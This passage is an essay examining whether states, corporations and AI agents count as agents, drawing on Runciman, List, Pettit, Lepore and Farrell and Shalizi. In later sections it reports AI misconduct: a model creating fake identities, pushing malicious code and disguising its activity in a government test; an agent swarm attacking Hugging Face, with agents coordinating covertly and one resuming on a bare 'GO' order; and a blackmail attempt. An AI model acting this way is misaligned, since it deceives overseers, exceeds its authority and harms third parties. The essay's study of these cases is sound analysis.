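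Runciman treats colonialism as something that states and corporations do when they go wrong, but many people first came under a modern state through conquest. His own examples are also evidence against a willing handover. He mentions the slaves of ancient Egypt and the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, whose employers, he says, treated them more like building material than like partners in a shared enterprise. One could follow Hobbes and say that people who submit to a conqueror have authorised him, but then "handing over" control would include giving it up at gunpoint.

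Most people alive today were born in a state that already existed, and nobody asked them about it, so they neither handed over control nor had it seized from them. There was also never a "we" that could have made the decision. Smith credits Runciman himself with pointing out that humanity is not a coherent political actor, and this is as true of the past as of the present.

Runciman means both that states and corporations control much of people's lives and that people gave them this control. Eagleton's history is a good argument against the second claim, at least as a general account, but not against the first, since a colonial government that nobody invited still decided who paid tax and who went to prison. The history still matters for legitimacy, because people who struck a bargain with the state can be told to keep their side of it, while people who lost control to an invader have a strong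 case for getting it back.

### Does the machine hide its owners?

Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean "collective". This is a little unfair, because Runciman explains that an automaton is something made rather than born. But Eagleton's worry is mainly political, that if the state is an impersonal machine, nobody in particular benefits from it or is to blame. He reads Runciman's independent state as an aspiration that leads people to accept their distance from power.

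In his interview with Lewis, Runciman said that impersonal institutions are a great achievement, because personal rule is inefficient, corrupt and dangerous. The American state continues when presidents change, and he thought Donald Trump dangerous because Trump made an impersonal machine personal. Runciman also thinks that people look for a human decision-maker because they find one more comfortable to think about. If there is a nuclear war, they will blame a madman, but the madman's order can kill people only because states have built an elaborate apparatus for carrying it out. Runciman would therefore change the apparatus as well as keep such people out of office.

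Runciman says the same about business. He says that someone with a brilliant idea but no company will not take over much. Jeff Bezos, for example, did not invent the idea of selling books by post, which Runciman thinks is about a century old, but he was a genius at building a company.

This is a good corrective to stories about lone geniuses, but the interview also included examples of people who know how to use the machine for their own ends, which supports Eagleton's side. Lewis mocked the idea of Mark Zuckerberg sitting at a dial that controls how much racism appears on Facebook, but then pointed out that Elon Musk had more or less done this at Twitter by changing the algorithm so that people who paid him $8 a month got more prominence. Runciman described the investor Peter Thiel as a libertarian who makes his money from the state, and said that Thiel understands power as a matter of personal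 connections and "corporate heft".

Both kinds of explanation seem necessary. We have to mention the company to explain why a change to Twitter's software affects millions of people, and Musk to explain why that particular change was made. Talk of artificial agents is misleading when it replaces the explanation in terms of people.

An account that mentions only the corporations can also make reform look simpler than it is, because it leaves out the people who will resist. Runciman cites a rough estimate, which he does not vouch for, that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for 70 per cent of carbon emissions. He argues that redesigning those corporations would be easier than changing everyone's habits, though he adds that it would be "very, very political". It would be political because particular shareholders, managers and workers would lose by it.

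### When AI joins states and corporations

Runciman says that states and corporations produced AI. States can waste money on a scale that no company board would tolerate, especially when they are fighting for survival, and taxpayers cover the losses. The United States military paid for many failures during the Second World War and the Cold War, but the same spending also produced the internet. Corporations then turned research into products. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, the machine-learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked.

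Runciman thinks that how these organisations work inside matters as much as the software they produce. When he spoke to Lewis, he gave the example of OpenAI, whose board had just sacked its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman said that even the smartest person in the world loses his job if a majority of a six-member board votes against him. Altman was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The board had the formal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff.

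In the book's later chapters, Runciman considers who will control AI. States and corporations may compete for control, and he sees China, the United States, the European Union and India already following different paths. He thinks states still have more power than corporations, because even the largest companies have neither an army nor a currency. Runciman says that when Zuckerberg announced a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped the project at once. Donohoe agrees that states are clearly more powerful, since corporations depend on laws that states make.

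*Silicon Sovereigns* is less confident, arguing that AI is moving economic and increasingly political power away from governments, many of which hesitate to regulate for fear of losing a competitive advantage. It compares technology companies today with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army. Today's companies lack that kind of power, but the essay suggests they may have more cultural and political influence.

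Donohoe understandably found this part of *The Handover* underdeveloped. For example, Runciman's three kinds of agent don't include financial markets. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* points out that Western governments borrow at rates the bond market sets, while Xi Jinping has at least partly brought market forces in China under the state's control. It asks whether the state will discipline AI or AI will discipline the state. The answer could well differ between countries.

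Runciman is more worried that states, corporations and AIs will cooperate and leave people out. He concedes that so far neither states nor corporations have managed to leave their "human origins and make-up" wholly behind. Kirkus Reviews (2023) quotes a similar remark from the book, that humans are the source of the state's "ability to function". But he believes thinking machines may change this, and may already be doing so.

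Donohoe objects to the whole argument on the grounds that states and corporations are made up of people. He says they have no life of their own because they do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. This doesn't follow, since the workers' company could not exist without its workers and still adopted a policy that all of them had opposed. Runciman can agree that every state so far has needed people and still ask what happens when states need fewer of them.

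In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) provides some evidence of this from inside a government, based on dozens of interviews about the British state with officials, advisers, technologists and members of parliament. He describes "a quiet handing over of control" to AI systems that draft officials' emails, summarise ministers' briefings and compose speeches for the House of Commons. In April 2025, officials were amused to read that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write laws, because text from a language model had already ended up in a British act of parliament, which they decided not to publicise.

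Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and Parliament still had to pass the act. The summaries may matter more than the drafting. A minister who reads only a summary will not weigh an objection that the system left out, so the system can influence the decision without anyone having decided that it should. People may also defer to a machine even when they have all the facts. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) cites a simulated drone-strike experiment in which people had to tell enemies from civilians. Although the decision was still theirs, they were likely to change their minds when an AI system contradicted them.

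However, Dunn thinks Britain is giving power to the companies in America and China that build the models. He sees this as a real handover to other people, and does not conclude that the British state is escaping human control.

### Lepore's artificial state

The American historian Jill Lepore takes a similar view in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), though her subject is digital infrastructure rather than the state that Hobbes described. *How Artificial Is the Artificial State?* (2024), a response to the magazine essay that introduced the term, quotes her original definition of it as a digital communications infrastructure that political strategists and private corporations use to organise and automate political discourse. Finn quotes a later version, in which governments take the place of the strategists and the infrastructure serves to "automate and ultimately control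 public discourse". Finn's examples go beyond elections to systems that recommend criminal sentences, sort job applications and approve credit cards.

Lepore's history, like Runciman's, starts in the seventeenth century, according to the Kirkus review of *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*. But the two use "artificial" very differently. Runciman thinks constitutional government was artificial from the start and works largely for that reason, whereas Lepore thinks the artificial state is destroying constitutional government. Lepore's artificial state also isn't an agent in Pettit's sense. It is an infrastructure with no goals of its own, so one has to ask who is using it and what for. Farrah Jarral, in a *Guardian* review excerpted by Loyalty Bookstores, takes Lepore's answer to be a tiny group of unelected businessmen.

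When Runciman's book came out, Lepore praised it in an endorsement that appears in BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The Handover by David Runciman*, but she called it a history of "earlier takeovers" by states and corporations, and a takeover does not require anyone's agreement. Her own book, as Porchlight Books' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* quotes it, describes the artificial state as "government without consent, even government without humans". The phrase "without humans" is hard to reconcile with Jarral's reading. If a few businessmen rule through the infrastructure, a very small number of humans still govern, and that calls for a different remedy than if no humans did.

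The 2024 response also criticizes Lepore for not making clear what ideal she is judging the artificial state against. Runciman would probably make the same criticism, since he thinks that people can only choose which kinds of artificiality to live with. Lepore has at least the beginnings of an answer. In an interview with Harvard FAS, she granted that there is nothing terrible about using the best tools to run a campaign, but she objects when campaigns extract data from machines instead of talking to constituents. By that standard, a government could use a great deal of software, provided that people could still speak to those who govern them and be listened to.

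Lepore and Runciman also seem to disagree about whether people can reverse what has happened, but Lepore is talking about the artificial state and Runciman about the state itself. Lepore says that people can dismantle the artificial state, as they dismantled feudalism, fascism and slavery, and Finn adds that it is brittle because it depends on many willing people continuing to believe in it. Runciman, quoted by Eagleton, says that the choice is between an imperfect state and no state at all. Both could be right, since a country could scrap automated sentencing and keep its courts. Lepore's examples also give Runciman some support. People resisted slavery and fascism in many ways, but it took states, with their laws and armies, to abolish slavery and defeat fascism. Smith draws a similar lesson from *The Handover*, that states and corporations are the best means people have of restraining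 AI, so people will have to repair them first.

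## Are AI agents agents in the same sense as states and corporations?

Runciman groups states, corporations and AIs together because all of them can act in the world, but a thermostat can do that too. List groups them by a stricter test. He published his comparison in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, and his examples of AI are mostly things like driverless cars, drones and trading systems. Today's AI agents can do much more, but they aren't obviously better candidates for agency, because the language models they run on sometimes give different answers to the same question.

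### Three kinds of hardware

List uses the familiar definition of an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. This definition doesn't specify what the agent is made of. Functionalist philosophers of mind think that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, and that different materials can play the same role, much as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. List applies this idea to agency and distinguishes three kinds of "hardware": biological for people and animals, electronic for robots and other AI systems, and social for group agents. He expects the boundaries between them to blur, and a ministry whose officials rely on a language model to summarise their briefings arguably combines two kinds already.

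List concludes that we can view a group agent as a special case of AI, built from an organisation instead of a computer. He borrows "social software", Rohit Parikh's term for voting systems and other procedures that we can understand as computations. The workers' company that gave up its pay rise is a simple example, since a spreadsheet could have counted the votes and derived the conclusion. On List's view, the company was the agent, and the workers and their chair were in effect running a program by hand.

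In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), List told Matija Franklin, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, that group agents are arguably the first artificial agents, and that the Roman Catholic Church is one of the oldest still in existence. If so, people have long argued about how to treat artificial agents. List thinks those arguments offer a template for AI, though he doesn't claim that all of them apply to it.

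The test is easy to pass, since even Pettit's bottle-righting robot passes it. So AI agents could be agents in the same sense as states without being much like states. List accepts that agents vary greatly in sophistication. He sets aside systems with limited capacities, such as a robotic floor cleaner, and says some may be better viewed as advanced tools. He focuses on systems that make high-stakes decisions on their own or operate freely in places nobody has arranged for them, as a driverless car does.

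### Is it enough to look like an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a less demanding test. He said that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. Taking the intentional stance means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. This works well for a chess opponent, but a volcano is easier to predict from physics. Views like Dennett's are called interpretivist because they hold that agency depends on how well an observer can interpret something as an agent.

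In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) uses the same evidence but is a realist about what it shows. He compares the evidence to a driving licence, which is a good sign that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to, and some people with licences have forgotten how. Similarly, if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, the system probably has the internal states that agency requires, but we could still discover that it doesn't.

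The appearance of agency is weaker evidence of agency in a language model than in an oil company, because the model was trained on human writing and nobody trained the company to imitate a person. People watching *Hamlet* can predict much of what the prince will do from his beliefs and desires, even though the prince does not exist and the actor playing him has different aims. Similarly, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about people with beliefs and goals, so we should expect its output to read like an agent's whether or not it has stable beliefs and goals of its own. Dennett's defenders could reply that his test requires a great many successful predictions, and that a few pages of convincing text are not enough.

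People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an algorithm can't be an agent. List points out that we can describe a human being as neurons and chemical signals, but a political scientist couldn't use that description to explain why somebody voted for a party. Likewise, an AI system may have beliefs and goals at one level of description and perform simple calculations at another.

List decides between the levels by asking what makes a difference to the action. A goal controls an action if the system wouldn't have acted that way without the goal, and would still have done so with the goal in slightly different circumstances. We can apply this test to the AI agent from the first section, which has to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon that lands before noon on Friday. If the instruction has given the agent a goal, changing "cheapest" to "shortest" should lead it to choose different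 tickets, including for other airlines and dates. If the user rewords the original request without changing its meaning, the agent should buy the same ticket as before.

### The three conditions applied to an AI agent

*Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with a "harness", ordinary software that carries out the model's instructions and reports the results to it. In the Lisbon case, the model writes an instruction to search a travel site, and the harness runs the search and adds the prices to the text the model works from next.

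The system arguably has representations. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, suggests that a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, encode information from the training text, while its activations, the temporary values inside the network, encode information about the task at hand. List cites a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark found individual artificial neurons in language models that reliably encoded coordinates in space and time. The representations held up when they varied the prompt. List also reports an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that a system trained only to predict text might develop beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They think whether this happens is largely an empirical question.

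Language models, however, can contradict themselves from one prompt to the next. *AI as Social Technology* warns that if governments consulted them as oracles, different officials could get radically different answers because of exact word choices, unstated assumptions or deliberate manipulation. This is a good reason to doubt that a model has a settled opinion about, say, a tax policy, but a weaker reason to doubt that the Lisbon agent represents a fare as €90, since the harness has just supplied the figure and the agent's next steps depend on it. Ministries also give different callers different answers, and people don't usually conclude from this that a ministry has no representations at all.

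Goals are harder to attribute to AI agents. Dai locates them in the user's prompt and in any fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. There is some evidence that AI agents can pursue a goal for a long time. Fourie describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute observed Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This sequence is difficult to explain without saying that the model was pursuing a goal throughout.

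Other incidents suggest that AI agents' goals can change abruptly. Shalizi and Farrell, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, describe an agent that had apparently paused during an unauthorised attack after realising what it was part of. It rejoined after another agent sent the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline. They think the message moved the agent into a different story. However, the agent's log recorded the message as an authorisation, so the agent may have had a fairly stable disposition to follow orders, like a soldier who stops and resumes firing on command. These incidents don't show how often AI agents lose track of their goals, but they do suggest that an agent can keep a goal through many obstacles and still drop it after a short message.

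One might object that these goals are not the agent's own, because a user or developer supplied them. Dai contrasts List and Pettit's "mechanistic" account of agency with a "volitional" one, which she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On the volitional account, an agent actively makes decisions based on its own internal desires, and Dai concludes that AI doesn't qualify. But a corporation's founders write its purposes into its charter, and its only desires come from its procedures and members. If the volitional standard excludes AI agents, it probably excludes many corporations too. AI agents and those corporations would then still be alike, but neither would be agents in the volitional sense.

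Action is the easiest condition to meet, because the Lisbon agent does buy a ticket and pay for it. Enactivist philosophers would still object. Fourie explains that they ground agency in the way living things are organised. An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that come from what it needs to go on existing, and actively regulate its dealings with the environment. Barandiaran and Almendros applied these criteria to current language models and concluded that they are not agents. A company comes a little closer to meeting them, since it has to stay solvent to survive and much of what it does serves that end, whereas nothing happens to a language model that books the wrong flight. But a company isn't alive either, so a strict enactivist would presumably deny that either is an agent.

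In his paper on free will, List says that agency belongs to the whole system that makes choices, not to the computer it runs on. The same model may be booking a flight for one person and checking a contract for another, with different goals and different information. It seems better to count these as two agents, each made up of the model, its instructions and the record of its work so far. That makes many AI agents very short-lived. An agent that books a flight may be gone once it has bought the ticket, whereas Dartmouth College has existed continuously since 1769.

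### Is a swarm of AI agents a group agent?

Developers now run hundreds or thousands of AI agents together in what they call swarms. If an organised group of people can be an agent over and above its members, perhaps an organised group of AI agents can too. Franklin asked List whether recent incidents were early signs of group agency. List called them scary for society and fascinating to study, then turned to his work on aggregation, the pooling of many people's answers.

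In a study from the 1990s, Nicholas Miller looked at multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland. He invented an "aggregate student" who gave whichever answer was most common in the class, and this student did much better on average than the real ones. Condorcet's jury theorem explains why. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three voters will be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

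The calculation depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. Copies of one AI model may well make the same mistakes, in which case adding copies won't help much. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Even when pooling works, it doesn't produce an agent. Miller's aggregate student got excellent marks, but it didn't want to pass the exam and couldn't have responded if the exam had been moved to another day.

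A real test case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged messages over shared infrastructure and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that there were roughly 1,200 of them. Understanding AI reports that the agents organised themselves into teams without being told to, divided up the work and called themselves a "collective" or a "swarm". The name is little evidence that they formed a single agent, since the strangers forming a human chain on Pettit's beach could also call themselves a team.

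War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes successive generations of agents who found the shared infrastructure and used it to communicate. They were a little like a corporation's board of trustees, whose members come and go while its minutes and business continue. Some agents also risked ending their own runs to pass information to the others. One had reasoned that its own utility might already be near zero and that sacrifice was therefore rational.

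But War on the Rocks also reports that some agents refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Disagreement alone doesn't stop a group from being an agent, since List counts a government as one even when its members are fighting over its aims. However, a government has ways to settle such disputes, and a minister who loses normally has to go along with the decision or resign. An agent that stays out of an attack is more like a bystander on the beach who doesn't join the chain.

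In the CBS News article, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm of AI agents to a colony of bees, and says that a colony may be better viewed as a single mind. But at Hugging Face some agents attacked and others refused, so what each one had read and done evidently made a difference. This counts against viewing a swarm as a single mind, even if its agents are copies of the same model and so more alike than bees.

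At the other extreme, Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, says that such systems only stack language models into a "stochastic flock". The phrase adapts "stochastic parrots", a well-known description of language models as reproducing likely patterns from their training data. He wrote this in February, before the incident. He reasonably worries that people will attribute thoughtful intent to code, as they already do to text. But a theory of swarms still has to explain the division of labour at Hugging Face.

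The discursive dilemma suggests a better test than either metaphor. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem applies to any voters with consistent opinions, human or not. If three AI agents disagree in the same way as the three judges, and a shared message board records the majority view on each question, the board will contain a contradiction. If the swarm can find the contradiction, correct it and get later agents to work from the corrected version, that is good evidence that it forms judgments as a group. If the agents just act on whichever messages they read, they are coordinating as individuals. By this test, the Hugging Face swarm looks closer to List's workers on strike than to the trade union that organises them, although the case is not clear-cut.

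Later swarms may be more like the union. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has explained that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Understanding AI infers that the models' cooperative habits did not arise spontaneously. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Those agents had a common task, and a developer who wants such a project to succeed has good reason to give the swarm better ways to keep its results consistent.

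### The view that AI is a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They see large language models as a social technology, which they define as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among human beings. Their other examples include markets, bureaucracies and democracy.

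*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that no one can keep track of a modern society in detail, so people rely on summaries that leave most of the detail out. The price of wheat, for example, condenses what thousands of farmers, millers and shippers know about supply and demand, and a baker can act on it without knowing any of them. Election results and government statistics are also summaries of this kind. A large AI model does something similar with text, and it can rearrange what it has summarised as well as pass it on.

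If this is right, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with other people. Farrell and colleagues describe this as a relationship, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. *AI as Social Technology* adds that researchers with access to the model and its training text can trace connections from an output to particular sources and their authors. Shalizi (2025) says that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

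The theory also explains why people mistake the technology for an agent. Farrell and colleagues think humans find large social systems hard to think about and so turn them into characters. They see chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, characters whom storytellers invented and listeners know to be unreal. Real agents perceive a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and design new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system might do all this one day, and that some robotics researchers are attempting it. But they say that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making the models bigger will not change this.

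Farrell and colleagues say that people can just as easily treat markets and states as though they were agents. They agree with List that AI resembles the state, but he takes both to be agents, while they think people are tempted to personify both. List can reply that their category of social technologies is too broad. A market fails his test for agency because it has no goals and no procedure for deciding what to do, whereas a bureaucracy belongs to a government that has both. A technology can also be an agent, as Hobbes thought the state was. Calling something a social technology therefore doesn't show that it isn't an agent. That would take an argument against group agents, such as those individualists have offered.

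The strength of the social-technology view is that it draws attention to who gains. *AI as Social Technology* gives the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. To build a national market, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect each load. Owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the blend barely qualified for a better grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. The grading system moved money from some people to others without having any goals, and an AI system could do the same. In such a case, asking what the AI wants would distract from asking who profits from it.

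The 2025 article is mainly about large models and covers agents that use tools in less depth. Shalizi and Farrell's newer essay on storybooks discusses these agents, comparing them to the illiterate singers whom Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers learned stock characters, formulas and situations and recombined them at each performance, rather than memorising epics of many thousands of lines. A language model has similarly learned the patterns of nearly everything people have written and digitised, including mathematics and computer code. With a harness, it can carry out the actions it narrates and build the results into the next part of the story.

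Shalizi and Farrell intend this account to improve on the parrot, and it clearly does. They also seem to concede a good deal to List, because a storybook that finds out how things stand, takes steps towards an outcome and changes course when a step fails meets his three conditions. Farrell still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, but List's definition doesn't require an agent to be one.

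### What would count against each side

The two views lead to different expectations about AI agents. If List is right, the best way to predict what an AI agent will do is usually to find out its goal and the information it is working from, and this should still work in unfamiliar situations. It would count against his view if small changes in wording regularly affected what agents do more than changes of goal did, or if engineers could predict AI agents just as well without mentioning goals.

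If Farrell and Shalizi are right, AI agents' behavior should follow the patterns of human writing. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. Failures should also resemble familiar stories, and one already has. Anthropic concluded that an attempt at blackmail by its model Claude originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Evidence against their view would include an AI agent that reliably revised its beliefs in a field where people had written almost nothing, or that kept to a new goal for which there was no familiar script.

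These tests can be hard to apply, for example in mathematics. An enthusiast would say that a swarm that solves a famous problem is obviously doing something new. Shalizi and Farrell disagree, and quote the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who describes OpenAI's agents as wrappers around the mathematical knowledge that people have built up over millennia. But human mathematicians also depend on that knowledge, and Shalizi and Farrell themselves say that a brilliant one can arrive at new ideas by assembling other people's insights. If every success counts as a recombination of human culture, no success could be evidence against their theory.

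A fairer experiment would test whether an AI agent keeps to its goal when the story it is given suggests abandoning it. Researchers could tell an agent to guard a vault in a simulated bank, then fill its messages with the characters and events of a heist film in which the guard changes sides. They could vary the plot, the wording and the length of the task, and compare how often the agent kept guarding the vault and how often it joined the robbers. The agent that rejoined the Hugging Face attack on the word "GO" is a single case of this kind, and it supports Shalizi and Farrell's view. Mythos 5's persistence in the British test supports List's view, although the model may have been playing the determined impostor, who is also a stock character.

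## Does it matter that no humans make up an AI agent's decisions?

A parliament's decision to pass a law consists of votes that people cast, but nobody's vote is part of an AI agent's choice when it buys a plane ticket, even though people wrote the software and asked for the ticket. List, who does more than most to bring groups and AI together, concedes this difference in a footnote. Group agents, he writes, "coalesce out of human agents", while people typically design AI systems and put them into operation. People therefore have a constitutive relation to a group agent, because they make it up, but only a causal relation to an AI system, which they bring about and influence. Chesterman makes a similar point about legal personality.

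Whether it matters that an AI agent has no human members depends on what human members do for a group. They might keep its decisions tied to what people think, make those decisions the people's own, or enable the group to understand a moral objection. If an AI agent can't get any of this from another source, it is unlike the states and corporations of the past.

### Members and makers

List wrote the footnote in reply to an anonymous referee, who pointed out that a theorem supports the claim that a group's agency doesn't reduce to its members' agency, while List had no such theorem for AI. List answered that he didn't need one. A group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, meaning that the members' attitudes fix the group's, and the impossibility theorem helps to show why the group can still be more than its members. Designers and operators causally influence an AI system, but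 its attitudes don't supervene on any set of human attitudes.

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same text and in the same way, except that the random numbers at the start of training differ. The two models may disagree about a hard case although no person has changed an opinion. A court can't do this if its judges hold the same views and follow the same procedure. (A committee that tosses a coin to break ties could, so groups don't always satisfy supervenience strictly either.)

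List compares the people who make an AI system to parents. Parents do a lot to shape their child, but the adult child is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold the parents responsible for what he does. List adds that AI systems might one day evolve in an artificial environment with no human designer. He also thinks they could become more autonomous than group agents, because a group cannot act unless some of its members act.

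List thinks this supports his parallel, since AI systems and groups would both be new agents, distinct from the people around them. But someone who thinks AI agents are fundamentally different from groups can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion, because a corporation's decisions depend by nature on what its members think and do, while an AI agent's decisions depend on what people think only if somebody arranges it.

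One reply is that people still shape an AI agent's decisions through its training. A language model learns from the writing of far more people than have ever sat in a parliament, and its developers then train it towards values they have chosen.

A parliament's decisions depend on what its members think now, while a model's depend on what people thought when they wrote its training text and trained it. If all the members of a parliament woke up opposed to a new tax, they would vote against it. If everyone whose writing went into a model woke up opposed to the tax, along with all the model's developers, a model that had recommended the tax the day before would keep recommending it until somebody retrained it or rewrote its instructions.

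The contrast is less sharp for institutions with old rules. In 1819, the trustees of Dartmouth College were still working under a charter from 1769, and the people who wrote it could no longer revise it. But a charter governs a college only as long as living people keep applying it, and List and Pettit count keeping up the procedure among the contributions a group depends on.

Developers can also shorten the delay. An operator who can correct an AI agent at any moment may have more influence over it than most members have over their organisation. A car responds to its driver, who is not part of it, much more closely than an army responds to the opinions of a conscript, who is part of the army. List himself notes that members may contribute to a group's actions unwittingly or involuntarily. So whether people are members of an agent or only causally related to it doesn't settle how much influence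 they have over it.

Human membership does guarantee that a group can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI agent can keep working after everyone who built it has stopped. The members of any group agent made up only of people therefore have the power to refuse, although how often they have used it is a question for historians.

### An AI as representative

People usually think that a law binds them because the state is theirs in some way, not only because it can punish them. Hobbes explains this by saying that subjects authorise the sovereign, which makes the sovereign's acts their own. If an AI system governed, could its subjects own its acts in the same way?

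Chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, is the best place to look for Hobbes's answer. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) describes the chapter as his fullest analysis of authorisation and representation, with no counterpart in earlier versions of his theory. An AI system might fit one of the chapter's roles (author, actor or thing represented) but not the others.

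An AI system could easily be represented by someone, as a bridge can be. Hobbes says that officers appointed by a pagan state could hold property in the name of a god, even though "an idol is nothing". In the same way, a legislature could let a human manager sue on behalf of an AI system. We would learn as little about the system from this as anyone learned about the god from the officers' property.

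Hobbes is stricter about what can be an author. Inanimate things cannot be authors, and neither can children or "madmen" while they lack the use of reason. They can own what a guardian did for them only if they later have the use of reason and judge those actions reasonable. An AI agent with the use of reason would therefore have a better claim to be an author than a bridge would. Hobbes might not even call such an agent inanimate, since he begins *Leviathan* by suggesting that automata have an artificial life.

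A system that held power would have to be an actor in Hobbes's sense, and he never considers whether an inanimate thing could be one. His definition of a person is broad, because it depends on whether people consider someone's words and actions as representing another's. An AI agent that orders paper in a customer's name seems to meet that definition, except that Hobbes uses the word "he". But when he describes the covenant that creates a state, the subjects appoint "one man, or assembly of men". They also submit their judgements to their representative's judgement, so the representative must at least be able to judge.

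Hobbes's sovereign makes no promises, so a machine could be sovereign even if it cannot make a promise and be held to it. A large number of people could agree, each with every other, to accept whatever a particular AI system decided as their own decision. Nothing in the logic of the covenant rules this out, apart from the reference to men. This may be more a reason to doubt the covenant than a reason to accept the machine as sovereign, since Hobbes also allows people to authorise a conqueror who would otherwise kill them.

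*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. It argues that societies can confer some of these without the others, for example to create an AI "individual" that can make contracts and be sanctioned. If this is right, a society could presumably also make an AI system its representative. That would settle whose decisions count as official, but the people living under those decisions could still reasonably ask why they should regard them as their own.

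Limited authority creates a more practical difficulty. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to reorder paper, and it signs a five-year lease on a warehouse to store it in. Like the client whose lawyer exceeds his commission, the shopkeeper doesn't owe the rent. On Hobbes's account, a human assistant who had falsely claimed authority to sign would owe it instead, "there being no author but himself". But if the AI agent can't be an author, nobody has authored the lease. Hobbes also describes sureties, people who undertake to do something if somebody else doesn't, and a developer could stand surety for its agents. Somebody would then be responsible for the lease, but only because a person or a company had agreed to be.

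If Runciman is right that the state can work no matter who staffs it, the human representative may matter less than all this suggests. He also compares a person in Hobbes's sense to an actor and a mask, which together make an artificial creature that is more than either. If how the state works depends more on the office than on who holds it, we might expect the office to keep working when an electronic occupant replaces a human one.

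This argument moves too quickly from replacing people with other people to replacing them with something that isn't human. States have replaced their officials countless times, but always with other human beings, who have a great deal in common. A foolish king and a clever one can both understand what a famine is like, both can be frightened by a rebellion, and both will die. The success of states at replacing officials is evidence that institutions can cope with ordinary differences between people, but we should be much less confident that they can cope with having no people at all.

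### Answering to reasons

Pettit uses the term "conversability" for the capacity to be challenged with reasons and to answer with them. If a customer complains that a bank's charge is unfair, the bank can defend the charge or drop it. List points out that many organisations have ethics committees and compliance departments to make such judgements and act on them. But perhaps the bank can understand the complaint only because its employees can. An AI agent has no members, so it could not get the capacity in this way.

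A referee raised this objection, and List replies that conversability is multiply realisable. An organisation is conversable if it responds to reasons as a whole, and an AI system might do the same through a different mechanism. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that a conversable AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular system is conversable. List says he is not claiming that truly conversable AI systems already exist.

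He suggests that developers could build moral judgement into a machine either by programming in moral constraints or by training it on examples, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the morally desirable response. Constraints make it easier to check in advance that the system will comply, but it is extremely hard to write down all of morality. Training may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. Either way, the system's moral competence would derive from the people who wrote the rules or judged the examples. A critic therefore has to argue that what the system takes from people in advance isn't enough for it to deal with an objection that none of them foresaw, and not just that its competence is derived.

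The workers' company helps to show what human members add. If an inspector asks why the company gave up the pay rise, it can cite its three premises, though no worker accepts all of them. But if the inspector asks why the danger is serious, either of the two workers who believe it is can explain why, or admit to having been wrong. So the company relies on its members to defend each step of its reasoning, even though the reasoning as a whole is its own.

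AI agents can also explain each step they take, often more fluently than a company's spokesman, but it is hard to tell whether the reasons they give affect what they do. One could give an agent a good objection and a bad one, in equally confident language, and see which changed its behavior. An agent that gave way to both would merely be compliant, while the explanations of an agent that gave way to neither would have no bearing on its actions. The agent that rejoined the attack on Hugging Face after receiving the message "GO" was responding to an instruction that contained no reason. Many companies would fail the same test, because they reply politely to every complaint and change nothing.

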